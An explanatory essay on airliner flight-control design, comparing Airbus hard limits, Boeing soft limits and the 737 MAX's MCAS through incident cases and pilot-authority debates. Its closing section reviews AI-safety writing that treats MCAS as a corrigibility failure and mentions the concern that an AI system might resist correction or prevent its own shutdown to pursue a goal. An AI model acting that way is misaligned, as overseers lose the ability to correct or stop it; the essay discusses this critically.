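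The procedure gave pilots the override that the Lufthansa crew had taken almost an hour to find. Like the instructions Boeing and the FAA issued after the Lion Air crash, it relied on the crew to recognise the fault and act while the nose was dropping. The BFU reports that Airbus considered the procedure provisional.

The permanent fix was better software in the ELACs. In 2016 an FAA directive required a version that was better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. After more work on the monitoring, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) ordered another upgrade for about 1,250 US aircraft. The pilots' union ALPA objected that A320 operators had 36 months to comply while operators of the other models had 24. The FAA kept the longer period, citing the overall risk and the supply of parts. Some aircraft could have flown without the final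 software until more than seven years after the Lufthansa incident.

A stuck vane should be detectable without comparing it to the other vanes, because a free vane moves constantly in flight. The A321's two stuck vanes had given constant readings for more than six minutes before the upset. BFU also collected analyses from airlines that searched recorded flights for this pattern to find out how often it happened.

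Airbus has since tried to reduce how much an aircraft loses when sensors fail. Airbus describes a programme called Safety Beyond Standard, which since 2020 has brought features of the newer A350 to older models. More protections and alerts stay available in alternate law, and the autopilot can keep flying through some sensor failures that used to disconnect it. Another feature estimates airspeed without the usual probes. Lift depends on speed and angle of attack, so a computer that knows the weight W, the load factor n and the angle of attack can solve for speed:

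V = √(2nW ÷ (ρ × S × C_L))

where ρ is air density, S is wing area and C_L is the lift coefficient at that angle. This would have helped the Air France crew of 2009. It does make airspeed depend on the vanes, though, so it is a backup for blocked airspeed probes and no help against frozen vanes.

### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down by itself at 35,000 feet in smooth air. Airbus traced the problem to corrupted data in a flight control computer, not to the angle-of-attack sensors.

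The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of accident records. The crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as faulty and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

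Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), narrowed the problem to one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions were not affected, so the weakness came with L104, which Airbus had introduced as a step in Safety Beyond Standard to make the aircraft more resilient.

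On 28 November 2025, the day of the alert, EASA and the FAA required airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before an affected aircraft next carried passengers. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) put the number of aircraft at about 6,000. Airbus estimated three hours of work for each. Many needed only a software upload, while others needed replacement computers.

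The role of radiation is less certain than the early announcements implied. The NTSB's account cites a concern about the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention solar radiation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports a lawsuit in which passengers blame the switch between computers instead and allege that JetBlue already knew of such a fault across its fleet. Both explanations could be right, since a corrupted value might disturb the elevators and also cause the switch. The NTSB was still investigating in August 2026.

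EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (April 2026) keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft. It also proposes to let airlines install approved versions besides L103+, and describes a malfunction of the computer as only a possible contributing factor.

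## Boeing soft limits on fly-by-wire aircraft

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995, seven years after the A320. Its computers apply soft limits at the edges of the flight envelope, and the 787 later used much the same approach. Near a stall, at too high a speed or in too steep a bank, the computers make the column or wheel harder to move, but a pilot who uses enough force can still go past the limit.

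In *Boeing B-777*, Boeing engineer Bartley (2001) distinguishes envelope protection, which deters a pilot from exceeding a limit, from envelope limiting, which prevents it. Bartley writes that the 777 uses only protection. The terms can be confusing because Airbus calls its hard limits "protections" too.

### How the pilot controls pitch and trim

The 777 has a column, wheel and pedals much like those of older Boeing aircraft. Mechanical links join the two pilots' controls, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. When the autopilot is flying, motors move the controls to match its commands.

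The pitch control law, C*U, starts from the same mix of load factor and pitch rate as the Airbus law and adds a term for speed. Niedermeier and Lambregts give it in this form:

C*U = C* − K × (V − V_ref)

where V is the airspeed, V_ref is the speed for which the pilot has trimmed and K sets how strongly the aircraft returns to that speed. With the column centred, the computers move the elevators to bring C*U to zero, so

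C* = K × (V − V_ref)

If the aircraft is too fast, the right-hand side is positive and the nose rises, and if it is too slow, the nose drops. The pilot therefore keeps the natural warning of low speed that the Airbus law removes, and Boeing could certify its own law under the existing rules on speed stability.

The trim switches move the stabilizer on the 737, but on the 777 in normal operation they change V_ref, and the computers then move the stabilizer to take the load off the elevators. The 777 pilot has to trim after a change of speed, but not after extending the flaps or landing gear.

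### Protection against stall, overspeed and steep bank

The stall protection begins by restricting trim. The computers do not accept a V_ref below a minimum speed. Suppose that this minimum is 200 knots (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the pilot slows to 180. The speed term becomes

K × (180 − 200) = −20K

which is a steady nose-down command. The pilot can cancel it by pulling on the column but cannot trim it away, so flying that slowly takes continuous effort.

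Closer to the stall, the computers increase the column force more steeply and stop trimming the stabilizer automatically. This should prevent what happened to the Air France A330 in 2009, when the stabilizer moved to its nose-up stop. Niedermeier and Lambregts still warn that a full stall can be hard to recover from under either Boeing's or Airbus's flight control laws. As the wing loses lift, the measured load factor falls below what the pilot is commanding, and the computers add nose-up elevator to make up the difference.

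Overspeed protection works the same way. The pilot cannot set V_ref above the maximum operating speed and has to keep pushing on the column to fly faster.

When the bank exceeds a preset angle, a motor turns the wheel back against the pilot, who can overpower it to bank more steeply. Bartley calls the added force significant but doesn't give a figure. The amount of force matters to a pilot who is tired or not very strong.

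The 787's roll law is closer to Airbus's. Moving the wheel commands a rate of roll, and the computers then hold the bank angle. According to a 787 pilot in Air Facts Journal, anyone who wants to roll the aircraft steeply should switch off the bank protection first. The pilot also notes that the computers prevent the aircraft from being trimmed into a stall.

Neither aircraft has a hard limit on load factor, so a pilot can pull hard enough to overload the structure.

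### Automatic thrust and the disconnect switch

The 777 also adds thrust when it gets too slow. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) explains that an armed autothrottle switches itself on if the autopilot is off and the airspeed stays below a calculated value for one second. It also switches on if thrust is too low for the phase of flight.

The autothrottle is harder to override than the control column. A pilot can pull the thrust levers back by hand, but in most modes the autothrottle then moves them forward again. Pressing the disconnect switch on the levers stops it but leaves it armed, so it can switch itself back on. To keep it off, the pilot has to turn off its two arm switches on another panel.

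The flight control system has three modes:

| | Normal | Secondary | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight computers calculate surface commands | Yes | Yes, with fewer functions | No |
| Soft limits | Yes | No | No |
| Trim switches on the wheel | Set a speed | Move the stabilizer | Move the stabilizer |

The system switches to secondary mode automatically after certain failures, such as a total loss of air data. A pilot can select direct mode at any time with a switch on the overhead panel, which disconnects the three primary flight computers. Simpler electronics then convert column and wheel positions directly into commands for the control surfaces. Airbus provides no equivalent switch.

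Boeing did not expect pilots to need the switch often. Each of the three computers has three sections that calculate the same commands and check one another. For critical data such as height above the ground, the computers take the middle of three readings, so one wrong value has no effect. If one source fails and the other two then disagree, the computers discard both. Two of the spoilers and a backup stabilizer trim work through mechanical controls.

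### Final authority for the pilot

Boeing (2000) explained this design in a statement at the Farnborough Air Show. It said that the final say over an aircraft belongs to the crew and not to the computers, and that technology should support pilots without taking their place. The 777's chief pilot, Frank Santoni, argued that linked controls and moving thrust levers keep pilots aware of what the aircraft is doing. Boeing cited research showing that people do complicated tasks better, especially under stress, when they can see and feel what is happening.

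The statement was also a sales pitch. Boeing said training pilots for the 777 cost 18 to 32 percent less than for competing aircraft, saving up to $315,000 per aircraft, and that its conventional controls made it easier for pilots to change types. Boeing later made a similar promise to airlines about the 737 MAX. But the principle did shape the engineering, and Bartley describes the pilot's ability to go past a limit as central to the 777's design.

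The main argument for the principle is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the pilots' union ALPA, made this case in Aviation Today. Airliners have to withstand 2.5 g in service, with a safety factor of 1.5 on top:

2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 g

Hard limits, such as those on Airbus aircraft, prevent the pilot from exceeding a set load limit. Rogers pointed out that overloading an aircraft may damage it, but less than hitting a mountain would. He proposed a button on the Airbus sidestick that would raise the load limit to 3 g on the first press and 3.5 g on the second.

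The extra load factor is available only at fairly high speed, because at low speed the wing stalls first. The most that a wing can produce is

n_max = (V ÷ V_stall)²

where V_stall is the stalling speed in level flight. An airliner approaching to land at 1.3 times its stalling speed can reach only about 1.7 g, which is below the Airbus limit. To reach 3.5 g, it would have to fly at nearly 1.9 times its stalling speed. Rogers's button would therefore do nothing for a slow aircraft that is about to hit a hillside on its approach.

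### The China Airlines upset of 1985

Supporters of soft limits often point to an aircraft that had neither hard nor soft limits. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes what followed.

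The autopilot countered the uneven thrust with the ailerons and spoilers, but it could not use the rudder, and the captain did not use it either. The aircraft slowed until the autopilot reached the limit of its roll control, and the aircraft began to bank to the right. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, at one point with its nose almost 70 degrees below the horizon.

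The captain pulled back on the column without knowing the aircraft's attitude. The recorder shows peaks of 4.8 g at about 30,600 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet. At about 11,000 feet the aircraft came out of the cloud and the captain could see the horizon. He levelled it at about 9,500 feet. It landed safely at San Francisco, and only two people were seriously injured.

The overload broke off about 10 feet of the left side of the horizontal stabilizer, along with the left outboard elevator, and a similar piece of the right side. It also permanently bent the wings upward by 2 or 3 inches. The NTSB found the auxiliary power unit in the tail broken from its mounts and resting on the doors below, although *Aviation Today* reports that it fell into the Pacific.

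At 5.1 g, the aircraft was well beyond the 3.75 g that its structure had to withstand. It probably survived partly because it was light. It weighed about 440,000 pounds, while a 747SP can take off at about 700,000:

lift in the upset: 5.1 × 440,000 ≈ 2.2 million pounds

lift at 3.75 g and maximum weight: 3.75 × 700,000 ≈ 2.6 million pounds

This comparison ignores how the fuel's weight is spread along the wing, but it suggests that the same pull in a heavier aircraft could have broken the wing.

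*Aviation Today* calls the recovery a triumph of rugged design. The case would support soft limits only if the crew had needed more than 2.5 g to stay out of the sea, and a rough calculation suggests that they did not. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive at a constant speed V and load factor n loses a height of

h = (V² ÷ g) × ln((n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1))

where γ is the dive angle at the start and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a dive of 68 degrees at a true airspeed of 450 knots, this gives:

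| Load factor | Height lost |
|---|---|
| 2.5 g | about 6,200 feet |
| 5 g | about 2,600 feet |

A gentler pull would have let the speed build up further, increasing the height lost, but the crew had more than 30,000 feet below them at the first peak and 19,000 at the second. They had trouble recovering because they did not know which way was up. A 2.5 g limit might have kept the tail intact and still let them save the aircraft.

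John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued instead that an A340 would not have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have stopped the autopilot from holding altitude as the speed fell. The aircraft would have descended and kept its speed. The 777 would probably have avoided the upset too, since its computers automatically apply rudder when its engines' thrust differs by more than about 10 percent of rated thrust.

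Lauber also thought that emergencies calling for more than 2.5 g were too rare to design for. Most airline pilots seldom exceed 1.25 g in their careers. Many more people die in aircraft that go out of control or fly into the ground while under control. Airbus designed its hard limits for those emergencies. Lauber objected to Rogers's button because another half g could turn an approaching stall into an actual one, and because there was no data to base training on.

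Lauber's argument is stronger as long as the sensors are working. Rogers's scenario of a windscreen full of rocks could happen, but the 1985 case does not resemble it. Rogers's argument for an override is more persuasive when the computers are wrong, as they were on the Lufthansa flight near Bilbao.

### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

Some pilots think people exaggerate the difference between Airbus and Boeing. In a letter published in Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems*, an anonymous reader argues that every jet has systems that warn or resist the pilot at the edge of the envelope. The reader says that Airbus has slightly more of them and sets them to act slightly earlier, and that the only real difference is the limit on load factor.

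The letter gets some details wrong. It claims that both Boeing and Airbus aircraft automatically push the nose down in a stall, but the 777's stall protection only increases the force needed to pull back the control column, and the pilot must lower the nose. It also describes the Air France A330 as under full control when it hit the sea, although the aircraft was stalled.

In the pilots' forum post *B777 FBW flight envelope protection*, alf5071h (2004) calls the two systems equal in most respects and notes that restricting a pilot's inputs to protect the structure is an old practice. On early aircraft, air loads on the control surfaces made the controls too heavy to move far. When powered controls removed those loads, designers added devices that stiffened the controls at high speed or high load factor. *Aviation Today* mentions two regional jets with stick pushers, which move the column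 forward near a stall. Pilots can disconnect the pusher on both.

Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire aircraft also have a lot in common, including automatic stabilizer trim. Airbus and 777 pilots spend most of a flight far from any limit, so it makes no difference then whether the limit is hard or soft.

FAA (1996) came to a similar view after a team of regulators, test pilots and researchers studied how crews worked with automation on aircraft from several makers. The team found problems specific to each design philosophy but considered the shared problems a greater threat to safety. Pilots of every aircraft type reported being surprised by the automation, and the team often heard them ask why it had done something and what it would do next.

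The difference still matters at the edge of the flight envelope, especially when the data are false. A 777 pilot can overpower a limit that activates wrongly or disconnect the computers with one switch, but the Lufthansa crew could do neither.

### False accelerations near Perth

The best-known case of a soft-limit aircraft acting on bad data happened on 1 August 2005. A Malaysia Airlines 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 36,500 feet on autopilot when its air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) began sending false acceleration readings.

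The unit contained six accelerometers and could keep working after one failed. According to the ATSB, the fault developed in this order:

```
1. June 2001: accelerometer 5 fails and gives high readings.
   The unit stops using it.

2. The unit's power goes off and on again, as it does whenever
   the aircraft is shut down. Because of a software error, the
   unit no longer treats accelerometer 5 as failed.

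3. August 2005: accelerometer 6 fails. The unit stops using it
   and brings accelerometer 5 back into the calculation.
```

The aircraft was flying at about 1 g, but the unit reported −2.3 g vertically, along with false sideways and forward accelerations, and marked all of them as valid. A control law that holds load factor would respond to such a reading by raising the nose, and the nose rose to about 18 degrees. The aircraft climbed to almost 41,500 feet, at up to 10,560 feet per minute, while its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158.

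The captain's display showed the aircraft close to both its stalling speed and its maximum speed. The autopilot's stall and overspeed protections activated together, and the autopilot stopped controlling pitch. The captain disconnected it and pushed the nose down. The stick shaker went off near the top of the climb. When the autothrottle added thrust, the captain pulled the levers back to idle.

The crew then made the recovery harder by trying the autopilot again, which was still using the false accelerations. After one attempt, the aircraft pitched up to 13 degrees and climbed another 2,000 feet. The FAA's 1996 team had noticed this habit in earlier accidents. Some pilots in trouble turned the automation on and hoped it would recover the aircraft, although designers had assumed they would turn it off.

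The autothrottle also kept switching back on, because the captain had tried to disconnect it but had left its arm switches on. It added thrust again during the approach, at about 3,000 feet above the ground, when the display once more showed a low speed.

With the autopilot off, the captain reported no further difficulty controlling the aircraft and flew it back to Perth, although the false accelerations continued until landing. The primary flight computers used the same data in manual flight, but they compared it with data from a second, independent unit, which limited the effect. Boeing had included this check to guard against strange outputs from the ADIRU, and kept it even after its analysis suggested that such outputs could not occur. The ATSB credits this comparison with preventing a more severe upset.

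The soft limits contributed little to the recovery. The false data affected the autopilot and the basic pitch control, which move the elevators throughout the flight envelope, and a soft limit does not stop a computer from giving a wrong command. The crew regained control because the column still worked, the autopilot was easy to disconnect and the aircraft had plenty of height.

The ATSB does not mention the crew using the switch that disconnects the flight computers. In October 2006, 14 months after the event, Boeing added information to the 777 training manual about disconnecting them. The crew also had no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because Boeing had thought the aircraft's redundancy made one unnecessary. Boeing added one that December.

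Every version of the unit's program had contained the software error, but an earlier version had happened to suppress its effect. Four weeks after the event, the FAA ordered airlines to go back to that version, and the manufacturer later corrected the error. Certification tests had never combined a failure that produced high readings, a restart and a second failure.

### Where MCAS departed from the principle

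Boeing's 2000 statement of the principle covered its flight decks in general, not only those of fly-by-wire aircraft, so it is fair to judge the 737 MAX by it.

In a real approach to a stall, MCAS was meant to feel somewhat like the 777's stall protection, since both make the pilot pull harder. The 777 does this through the column, so a pilot who pulls harder still gets more elevator, and the automatic stabilizer trim stops so that it does not work against a recovery. MCAS did it by moving the stabilizer, and pulling harder did not stop it because Boeing had bypassed the column cutout.

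A soft limit is also meant to warn the pilot. Bartley writes that a 777 pilot can tell from the extra force on the wheel that the aircraft is leaving its normal envelope. The Lion Air pilots also felt a heavy column, but they could not know what the force meant because nobody had told them that MCAS existed.

The FAA's 1996 team had recommended that crews receive a description of their aircraft's envelope protections, including their limitations and when they were unavailable. The team reasoned that pilots who do not know how an automatic system works will form their own idea of it from what they see, and that idea may be wrong. This reasoning applied equally to MCAS, although Boeing could argue that MCAS was a handling aid and not an envelope protection.

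A 777 pilot can overcome a soft limit by pulling or turning harder on the control already in hand. Boeing could argue that MAX pilots also had final authority, which is literally true, because they had switches that could stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer. However, the one crew that saved its aircraft with those switches first had to work out which ones to use.

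## MCAS, hard limits and soft limits compared

MCAS, Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft limits can all work against a pilot, but they differ in how much evidence each needs before acting and how easily a pilot can undo the result. The table compares the original MCAS with the normal control laws of the A320 family and the 777.

| | Original MCAS | Airbus hard limits | Boeing 777 soft limits |
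|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | One angle-of-attack vane at a time, although the aircraft has two | Three angle-of-attack vanes | Two or three sources, depending on the quantity |
| Response to disagreement | None | Computers reject the reading that differs most; after several failures, limits drop out | Computers take a middle value or compare independent units; after some failures, limits drop out |
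| What a pilot must do to override | Trim after every command, or cut power to the trim motor | Switch off two of the three air data references | Pull, push or turn harder, or use one switch |
| Cap on the automation's authority | 2.5 degrees of stabilizer per command, with no cap on the total | No dependable cap: on false data, even full back stick may not stop the nose from dropping | Extra control force that a pilot can overpower |
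| Signs that it is acting | Turning trim wheels and a heavier column, but no message and no mention in the manual | A band on the airspeed display, but nothing through the stick | A heavier column or wheel, plus warnings |

A single MCAS command had less authority than an Airbus hard limit. But Airbus compares readings from three vanes, while MCAS could use readings from just one to drive the stabilizer to the end of its travel through repeated commands. A soft limit needs less protection from bad data because the pilot can overpower it.

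MCAS also went against the design principles of both Boeing and Airbus. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the think tank CSET, reprints a summary of these principles by the human-factors specialist Kathy Abbott. Boeing's principles give the pilot final authority. Airbus's say automation must not work against the pilot inside the normal flight envelope unless safety absolutely requires it. MCAS violated Airbus's principles too, because neither accident aircraft was near a stall when it began trimming against its pilots.

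### Flight trials of terrain escapes

The US pilots' union ALPA compared a hard-limit aircraft, the A330-200, with a soft-limit one, the 777-300, in flight. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) describes simulated escapes from terrain in the A330 at Toulouse and the 777 at Seattle. The pilots tried both the technique airlines taught for conventional aircraft, raising the nose at 3 degrees per second, and more abrupt pulls that relied on the computers.

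In the A330, pulling the stick fully back gave better and more consistent results than the conventional technique, with no greater risk of leaving the flight envelope. In the 777, an abrupt pull to 17.5 degrees nose-up also generally worked better than the conventional technique. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots made a set pull without correcting it, but when they had to adjust the pull to reach a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330.

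The evaluation team nevertheless preferred soft limits. It called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of emergencies that designers had not foreseen. As an alternative, it suggested hard limits with a cut-out switch for the pilot. The union wanted more authority for pilots, so its finding in favour of the A330's handling is more believable than the same finding from Airbus would be. However, the trials compared the designs only with working sensors, not with false data.

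The trials also showed that no US airline flying Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft was following Airbus's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Pilots get the full benefit of a hard limit only if they trust it enough to pull the stick all the way back.

The 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, suggests how much precise control can matter. The pilots of the conventional Boeing 757 pulled up when the terrain warning sounded, but the aircraft hit a mountain. According to the accident report that Rogers quotes, holding the best angle of attack throughout could have taken it about 300 feet above the point of impact. To maintain that angle in an Airbus, a pilot would have needed only to hold the stick back.

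Rogers also cites a simulated dive in a Boeing 727 in support of exceeding 2.5 g. The pilot recovered at a peak of 3.5 to 4 g, losing more than 5,000 feet and levelling off less than 5,000 feet above the ground. A 2.5 g pull from a 45-degree dive at constant speed loses about 1.8 times as much height as a 3.75 g pull, according to the pull-out formula used for the 1985 China Airlines dive. Losing that extra height could mean hitting the ground, but one simulated dive is not enough to establish how often pilots would face that situation.

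### Whether pilots understand force at the limits

A soft limit warns pilots through force, so its usefulness depends partly on how they interpret that force. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this by adding force or vibration to the sidestick of a simulated A320-like aircraft. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) summarises three designs. Pilots tried each one in windshear, a sudden change of wind, which pushed the aircraft close to its limits.

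Eleven Airbus pilots tried a stick that ticked at the edge of the safe envelope, shook at low speed and grew stiffer near a limit. They said it made them more aware of the situation, but it produced no significant change in height lost, safety margins or workload. Another 24 pilots with private or light-aircraft licences tried a vibration that showed which way to move the stick. It did not improve their flying either, though they may have learned the task faster with it.

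The third design made the stick stiffer and moved it towards a safe position. The Delft study, *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection*, compared 36 private pilots in three groups, which had this guidance, vibrations or no feedback. In the first windshear, pilots with guidance lost 316 metres on average, compared with 394 metres for those with no feedback, but individual results varied so much that the difference could be chance. The guided pilots also exceeded the angle-of-attack limit by less than the other groups, though the difference was statistically significant only against the vibration group. When the researchers switched the guidance off, the pilots who had relied on it immediately did worse.

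That dependence matters because a sensor failure can remove the guidance just when the flying becomes difficult. When Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015) added force cues to hard limits, pilots could tell when the automation was limiting them, but could not consistently tell when the aircraft's condition had changed.

Airbus may have had little choice about using hard limits. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, that found increasing stick force works poorly as a soft limit when the stick has little travel. The modest Delft results are consistent with this, although the researchers were adding cues to hard limits rather than replacing the limits.

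### Loss-of-control accidents by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) credits envelope protection with a large fall in loss-of-control accidents. It sorts jets into generations. Generation 3 has electronic displays and flight management systems and includes the 737 MAX. Generation 4 has fly-by-wire controls and includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as Airbus's own aircraft. These are the rates per million flights for the ten years to 2025:

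| | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents of all kinds | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal loss-of-control accidents | 0.06 | 0 |

Over the whole period since 1958, Airbus puts generation 4's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 percent below generation 3's.

The difference is probably real, but it says little about whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of the roughly 21 million generation 4 flights in 2025. That leaves about 4.4 million for the 777, the 787 and all other types. Ten years at that level would be 44 million flights. At generation 3's rate, the expected number of fatal loss-of-control accidents would be

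44 × 0.06 ≈ 2.6

and the chance of having none would be

e^−2.6 ≈ 7 percent

The same calculation for Airbus aircraft gives about 10 expected accidents and almost no chance of none. Both calculations overstate the number of flights, because traffic was lighter earlier in the decade. Even with half as many flights, the Airbus record would be hard to explain by luck. The other types' record is too short to show whether soft limits do as well.

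Airbus sells most of the aircraft that have the best results, and it also chose the definitions. It counts an accident as loss of control only if a system failure was not the main cause. It also leaves out flights without paying passengers or cargo, which excludes the A320 that crashed near Perpignan with two frozen vanes. The statistic therefore measures how well protections prevent pilots from losing control, and largely excludes accidents in which automation acts on false data.

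The generations differ in other ways too. Generation 3 includes older designs such as the MD-80, and aircraft of different ages can have different operators, maintenance and training. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that the airline association IATA counted no loss-of-control accidents that year, but this is weak evidence about fly-by-wire because it covers a single year and many conventional aircraft were still flying.

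### What a second reading does to the odds

A high angle-of-attack reading can mean that the aircraft is close to a stall or that the sensor is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two:

odds after a reading = odds before it × (probability of the reading if a stall is near ÷ probability of the reading if it is not)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an aircraft really comes close to a stall on 1 flight in 100,000. A vane reads falsely high on 1 flight in 1,000,000, and reads falsely normal in 1 of every 10,000 real approaches to a stall. If one vane reads high, then

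1/100,000 × (1 ÷ 1/1,000,000) = 10

The odds are 10 to 1 that the danger is real. Real approaches to a stall are rare, but in this example false readings are rarer. Now suppose the second vane reads normal:

10 × (1/10,000 ÷ 1) = 1/1,000

The odds are now 1,000 to 1 that the high reading is false. The original MCAS did not use the other vane, so it acted in both cases. It also did not take a normal airspeed into account.

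Even odds of 10 to 1 may not justify acting. Automation should act only if

odds that the danger is real > harm of a false activation ÷ harm of a missed one

The regulators found that the MAX could fly safely without MCAS, so a missed activation would do little harm. If a false activation were 100 times as harmful, odds of 10 to 1 that MCAS was needed would be too low to justify activating it. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* allows that one sensor might be acceptable, and even preferable to voting with two, if a false activation were manageable. Boeing had assumed that a false activation would be manageable, but the accidents showed otherwise.

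The same method shows how a shared fault can turn a majority vote among three vanes against the evidence. Suppose two vanes read high and one reads normal. With the same invented figures, there are two explanations:

Stall near, one vane falsely normal: 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1 billion

No stall near, two vanes falsely high: 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 1 trillion

The majority is right by 1,000 to 1. But if 1 false high reading in 100 has a cause that affects the second vane as well, the other explanation becomes much more likely:

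No stall near, two vanes falsely high: 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million

The odds are now 10 to 1 that the lone vane is right, but a majority vote would reject it. Ice caused this kind of shared failure on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao. Lightning can also cause it. Rogers cites a conversation with Boeing's director of flight test about lightning strikes that welded both of an aircraft's vanes in place.

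### When automation may overrule a pilot

Charles Billings, a NASA human-factors researcher, argued for giving the pilot final authority. Rogers quotes Billings's view that technology cannot eliminate human error, and adds that a designer's error may replace the pilot's. John Lauber, who had led human-factors research at NASA before joining Airbus, defended hard limits. Their disagreement is mainly about how quickly someone must act, how good the automation's evidence is, whether a mistake can be undone, and what the pilot knows.

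Hard limits have the advantage when a pilot has only seconds to react. According to Aviation Today, about 100 feet separates survival from death in most collisions with terrain, so a slightly faster pull can decide the outcome. Even the pilots' union saw the value of this, and its committee suggested that the 777's computers treat an abrupt pull as a demand for the best performance within the limits, then let the pilot pull past them.

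This argument supports automation that helps pilots do what they are already trying to do, but it gives much less support to automation that opposes them, as MCAS did.

Rogers pointed out that if pilots cannot override a faulty warning system, the system is in command of the aircraft. Lauber conceded that Airbus's designers had probably not foreseen everything, but said the limits help prevent common accidents. Airbus's record supports Lauber on how often pilots need protection, but it does not show that pilots should be denied a quick way to switch off a protection when its data are false.

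Lauber compared hard limits to anti-skid systems, which release and reapply the brakes automatically and stop an aircraft better than a pilot could. Rogers answered that pilots still work the brakes with their feet and can switch the anti-skid off. The comparison fits Airbus's elevator commands better than it fits MCAS, because MCAS's effect on the stabilizer lasted until a pilot reversed it.

Pilots may also have information that the computers lack. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and aquaplaned. The computers locked out reverse thrust until both main wheels carried enough weight, and the aircraft could not stop on the remaining runway. The pilots could tell that they had landed but had no way to override the lockout. The investigators recommended looking at an emergency override. Rogers also gives the example of the F-16 fighter, whose hard limits did not allow enough control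 movement to recover from a type of stall its designers had not predicted. The pilot could only eject, and the designers later added an override.

Pilots can also be wrong. The Air France crew in 2009 ignored a correct stall warning, and an override switch would be useless or harmful to a crew in that state. This is the best argument for hard limits, but such limits need good data. When the computers have independent, consistent data, they should be hard to override by accident. When the data conflict, the limits should turn off automatically or a pilot should be able to remove them with one action. The union's suggestion of hard limits with a cut-out switch comes close to this. It would keep the A330's advantage near terrain and could have spared the Lufthansa crew from holding the stick back for most of an hour. Lauber's objection that there were no data on which to base training still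 needs an answer, because a switch used at the wrong moment could cause the accidents the limits prevent.

### How writers on AI have used the case

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the MAX crashes as incident 320 and includes reports such as *AI Safety, Leaking Abstractions and Boeing's 737 Max 8* (2019). MCAS was a fixed rule that learned nothing from data and had no model of the pilot, so it was not AI as the term is usually used today.

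The best-known LessWrong post comparing MCAS to an AI system is *Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure* (2019), by a user called Shmi. An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Shmi argued that MCAS was not corrigible because it came back on after pilots countered it, whereas a car's cruise control switches off when the driver brakes. The contrast is apt because earlier 737s had a similar safeguard, the column cutout. But Shmi wrongly said that pilots had to disengage the autopilot to stop MCAS, which worked only when the autopilot was already off.

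Shmi offered MCAS as an answer to *What are some good examples of incorrigibility*, a question about AI systems that control the channel people use to correct them. Shmi admitted that calling MCAS an agent was a stretch and that it would probably not resist a software update. Researchers worry that an AI system might prevent its own shutdown because being shut down would keep it from reaching a goal. MCAS is a good example of a badly designed override, but not of a machine resisting correction. Boeing's engineers bypassed the column cutout on the MAX, and MCAS had no means of working around the switches that cut power to the trim motor.

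A later LessWrong post, *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. It calls MCAS *aligned*, meaning it was trying to do what its designers wanted, and blames the crashes on false data. Commenters objected that on this definition almost any machine that kills someone could count as aligned. The post also understates the design's faults. It calls the circumstances particularly unlikely, but KNKT held that Boeing should have foreseen a sensor failure.

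The CSET report cites the crashes in discussing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, but they are a poor example of it. The MAX pilots were fighting MCAS, not trusting it, and at least the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The Ethiopian crew's repeated attempts to engage the autopilot are a better example. Still, the report is right about the broader point that keeping a human in the loop does not prevent accidents if the human lacks the training and information to take over.

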